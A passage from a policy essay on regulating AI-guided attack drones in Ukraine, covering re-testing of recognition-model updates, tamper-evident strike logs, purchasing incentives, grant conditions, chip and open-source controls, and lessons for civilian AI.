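In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a legal registry that would tie each AI system, including weapons, to a responsible person or organisation. The registry would require a new verification if an update made a weapon differ from the version reviewers had seen. In Ukraine, the ministry could run this verification inside Avengers Labs, using pictures the makers never see.

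The computer needs only minutes for this, so the time cost depends mainly on how many sound updates the test rejects. A test that allows no errors on 3,000 civilian vehicles would fail even a good model, one that makes only one error in 5,000, 45% of the time. A test on 10,000 vehicles that allows up to four errors works much better:

| Model's true error rate | Chance of passing one test |
|---|---|
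| 1 in 5,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| 1 in 500 | less than 0.01% |

Makers could still pass by taking the test repeatedly. A firm whose models always make one error in 1,000 has only a 3% chance of passing each time, but if it submits a new version every week and the ministry uses fresh pictures, it has a 79% chance of passing at least once in a year. The ministry could respond by making the test stricter after each failure or adding together the results of a firm's recent attempts.

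A more direct way to evade the test is to pass it and then install different software. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, raises this objection to any advance inspection of weapon software, since an army could upload a modified version soon afterwards. Makers could build modules that run only software with the ministry's digital signature. That would stop a unit's technicians and honest makers from skipping the test by accident, but a dishonest maker could design its module with a hidden way to load unsigned software. The ministry would also have to guard the signing key from Russia.

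Most urgent updates deal with jamming. If makers kept the recognition model and the response to a lost link in separate, signed files, they could change the radio software within hours and re-test only when those two files changed. No army is known to have tried such a system with hundreds of suppliers. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation of their design as an open question.

### Tamper-evident strike logs

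Altmann, a physicist who studies disarmament, and Mark Gubrud proposed a way to check human control after an attack in 2013. ICRAC (2018), the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, recommends the same approach for a treaty because nobody can practically prove that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. Altmann describes it as follows:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the names of the operator and the commander responsible. The weapon keeps its own record of when it fired.
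2. Software computes a digital fingerprint of each record, a code from which nobody can reconstruct the record itself.
3. The state keeps the records, and an international organisation collects only the codes.
4. Months later, when the information no longer matters to the fighting, inspectors request some of the records, at random or because of a suspicion. They compute the codes again and compare them.

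In Ukraine, a body that neither buys drones nor commands their crews could hold the codes. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could do this before any treaty exists. He expects the extra cost to be negligible next to that of the weapons, since armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks and the software exists. Crews would lose little time because the recording is automatic.

Random checks can work with few staff. If crews or commanders had falsified 5% of the records, inspectors who picked 59 at random would have a 95% chance of getting at least one false record, though they would still have to recognise it.

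Small attack drones fit the scheme badly because they destroy their own records. Altmann proposes that these weapons send their data to the control station before the attack, but he says the rules for this still need to be worked out. If jamming cuts the link after lock-on, the record would show what the pilot marked but not what the drone hit. The scheme also uses a signal from the control station to prove that a link existed at the moment of attack. Most drones with terminal guidance are designed to attack without a link, so inspectors would have to treat lock-on as the moment of human control. Video from a second drone could supply some of the missing evidence.

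A matching code proves that nobody changed a flight record later, but not that the crew recorded every flight. The state could look for missing records by giving every drone a serial number and comparing deliveries with logs and reported losses. Investigators could also examine wreckage. Kallenborn suggests that a drone with no means of receiving commands probably acted on its own, while one without an AI chip almost certainly could not have. He warns that encryption and self-destruction can prevent this analysis. Ukraine could avoid the encryption problem with its own drones by requiring makers to deposit their keys.

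A log records an attack, but somebody still has to report that the strike was wrongful. The cases suggest that units and makers should have a legal duty to do so. This is an inference, though the draft American defence bill that the Arms Control Association described would require similar records. Crews who expect prosecution for an honest mistake will hide it. Ukraine would need to separate reports for fixing software from criminal investigations, while still prosecuting deliberate attacks on civilians. No test has shown that crews would report reliably on these terms during a war.

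### Counting wrongful strikes in purchasing

The ministry already uses combat data to rank drones. A ranking by hits alone can favour a module that makes more wrongful strikes, so the ministry could exclude any module whose error rate exceeded a limit. No published source sets out this proposal for Ukraine.

This would not delay a drone's first use, since the evidence comes from combat. At October's rate of 8,300 hits a day, ten extra seconds of analysis per video would add 23 hours of work a day, which would take three more analysts. But people may die before a fault shows up in the figures, so purchasing data can't replace a test before use.

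Units could evade the rule by not reporting errors, especially if they liked the module and feared losing it. The expected penalty for hiding an error must therefore be higher than the penalty for reporting it. If investigators find a quarter of hidden wrongful strikes, the penalty for hiding one must be more than four times the penalty for reporting it. For an honest mistake, the simplest solution is to deduct points only if the unit conceals it. The maker could still lose sales over a reported error, so it would have a reason to press friendly units not to report it.

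Purchasing incentives have better evidence that they can change behaviour than the other proposals do. Crews changed what they aimed at when the ministry changed the value of targets. But those crews received the rewards themselves, and nobody has tested whether a maker improves its recognition model when it loses orders because of errors.

### Conditions on grants, data and export permits

Brave1, the ministry and the export control service could each require firms to accept re-testing and incident reporting before giving them money, data or a permit. The idea that such conditions could cover autonomy is an inference from how Ukraine already enforces other commitments. Under the "Made for Victory" programme, which pays for makers' equipment, a firm must create at least five jobs within six months, meet targets for tax payments and confirm its compliance every quarter for three years. If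 it misses any condition, it must repay an amount equal to the grant, according to Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues in a study for the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research centre. The state could add re-testing of every new recognition model to conditions like these without creating a new kind of contract.

Attaching a condition to Brave1 grants would add little delay, because officials already review the applications. In August 2025, a review took six weeks on average. But a firm can avoid the condition by not applying. One maker said it had invested $700,000 in a product for which Brave1 offered $25,000. Few firms would accept a serious restriction on their main product in return for a grant that covers less than 4% of its cost.

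Access to battlefield data is worth more to a young firm and is harder to replace, so attaching conditions to that access would probably have more effect. Export permits come too late to influence a drone's first years in combat. Conditions like these can support a rule that applies to every purchase, but on their own they would mostly bind firms that need help.

### Controls on chips and open-source software

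Chips seem a good place to impose limits because far fewer firms make them than make drones. Savchii and colleagues count more than 900 Ukrainian makers of unmanned systems and find that most still depend on imported electronics. Ukrainian firms supply about a quarter of the flight controllers and related electronics, 14% of the thermal cameras and almost none of the daylight cameras. The microcontrollers and other chips come from the United States, Europe and Asia, with production concentrated in China and Taiwan.

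Governments designed their AI chip controls mainly for data centres that train large models. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that even these controls weaken over time, because more efficient methods let developers do the same work on less powerful hardware. Drone guidance needs comparatively little computing power, because the onboard chip only has to run a small, already trained model. The same kind of chip can run a factory camera or a delivery robot, so a seller can't tell from the chip which targets the customer will train a model to find.

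Export controls have not kept such chips out of Russian weapons. The V2U is a Russian drone that can search for targets on its own. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence reported that it used an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor on a Chinese-made computer, although the United States had restricted chip exports to Russia since 2022. The finding doesn't show how many chips got through, or whether the controls made them more expensive and slower to obtain. Tighter controls might still reduce Russian production, but they would also hurt Ukraine if suppliers applied them to all small AI chips.

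Controls on open-source flight software have even less reach. Anyone can download an autopilot such as ArduPilot, change the code and keep using it after the original disappears from the internet. These programs mostly keep an aircraft stable and on course, so a developer has to add the software that recognizes targets and decides to attack. Kallenborn notes that building a simple autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and that hobbyists have built paintball turrets that aim themselves. Butler and colleagues find that custom and open-source drones fall outside civilian certification.

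Banning open-source code would also deprive inspectors of software they can read. Ukraine could instead require makers to declare which version they use and what they changed.

### Does competition defeat every rule?

The most general objection to all these proposals is that no side in a war can risk restraint. Dasdan describes this as a game in which each player does better by pressing ahead, whatever the others do, even though all might prefer that everyone held back. He illustrates this with the drone war. States had discussed limits on weapons for years, yet Ukraine produced about 2.2 million drones in 2024, and forecasters expected more than 4.5 million in 2025. Jamming adds to the pressure. By one estimate he cites, about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because of jamming or because the target is out of range.

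Having many firms weakens each one's incentive to test its drones. Suppose a scandal over unsafe drones would cost the industry $10 million in lost exports, and a firm could save $100,000 by skipping the tests that would prevent it. If the industry had four equal firms, each would bear $2.5 million of the loss and have good reason to test, but if it had 200, each would bear only $50,000 and would gain by skipping the tests.

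Dasdan draws only limited conclusions from the drone war. Russia and Ukraine had no agreement to limit drones, so the growth in production can't show that one would have failed. He also doesn't claim that both countries would prefer mutual limits, since these might favour one of them. And the number of drones is a poor measure of unsafe autonomy, because pilots steer most of them.

The objection also treats competition with Russia and competition among Ukrainian drone makers as the same thing. Ukraine cannot make Russia test its recognition models, but it can stop its own makers from gaining an advantage over each other by not testing. In the first half of 2026 the state signed drone contracts worth about $7.4 billion, more than the value of the industry's entire output in 2025. Exports were tiny, so the state has a degree of power over drone makers that few governments have over an industry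 they don't own.

Suppose a careful firm earns $80 on each drone. A careless rival spends less on testing, earns $100 per drone and sells 50% more of them, so it makes $150 for every $80 the careful firm makes. If the state has a probability *p* of discovering this and cancelling the careless firm's orders, that firm's expected profit is 150(1 − *p*), and the careful firm does better when *p* is above 47%. If the careless firm must also pay a $150 penalty when caught, its expected profit falls to 150 − 300*p*, and a 24% chance of discovery is enough. A buyer that rarely inspects software may therefore have little influence over how carefully firms test it, even if it pays for every drone.

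The threat to cancel orders is credible because other makers could replace the lost supply. Savchii and colleagues report that Ukrainian firms could make up to 10 million drones a year if the state ordered them, more than twice the 2025 forecast. A shortage of imported parts could reduce that figure. The state would also find it harder to drop a module used on dozens of drone models. It has less leverage over drones that volunteers or foreign governments pay for, though it can set conditions for using them.

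The weakest point in the reply is the motive of the buyer, the ministry. It is under the same pressure from Russia as the manufacturers, and its leaders have said they want more autonomy in weapons. A single buyer can prevent its suppliers from racing each other towards autonomy, but it may decide to pursue that race itself. The proposals are most realistic where safety also makes weapons more effective, as when it stops drones from attacking their own side or hitting decoys. Protecting civilians can mean hitting fewer targets, so the ministry needs an outside body, the law or its foreign funders to hold it to a limit.

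### What carries over to civilian AI

Many small firms also develop civilian AI, often from shared components, but they sell to thousands of customers rather than a single buyer. Some of the measures would work for civilian AI only if something else filled that buyer's role.

| Measure | What would replace the state as buyer |
|---|---|
| Approving shared components | A law that makes approval a condition of sale |
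| Re-testing after updates | A regulator or laboratory with its own secret test data |
| Tamper-evident logs and incident reports | A legal duty, or insurers that refuse cover without logs |
| Counting errors in purchasing | Published error rates, which customers may ignore |
| Conditions on grants and data | Nothing, for firms that don't need either |

The technical lessons are the most applicable to civilian robots. Like a drone maker that installs an encrypted module, a firm that builds a delivery robot around another company's vision model can't see how that part will fail. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) recommends mandatory testing and certification for civilian AI that acts in the physical world, and finds that existing rules for robots are poorly suited to systems that keep learning. A secret test that takes minutes would be as useful to a robot company with eight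 employees as to NORDA.

Civilian regulators also have advantages that Ukraine lacks. They can usually delay a product without endangering soldiers, and the people it injures can sue. Perlo and colleagues want clearer liability rules for this reason. A small firm may still be unable to pay for the harm it causes, so compulsory insurance would matter more for small firms than for large ones.

The power to exclude a careless firm from the whole market is the hardest part to reproduce. Blycha and colleagues suggest a partial substitute that would apply to AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf. Each organisation would refuse to deal with an agent that wasn't in an independent registry. If enough banks, shops and public offices did so, an unregistered developer would lose most of its customers, much as a Ukrainian weapons maker would if the defence ministry stopped buying. But each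 organisation would be tempted to make an exception for a cheap and useful product, so the rule would probably need to be required by law.
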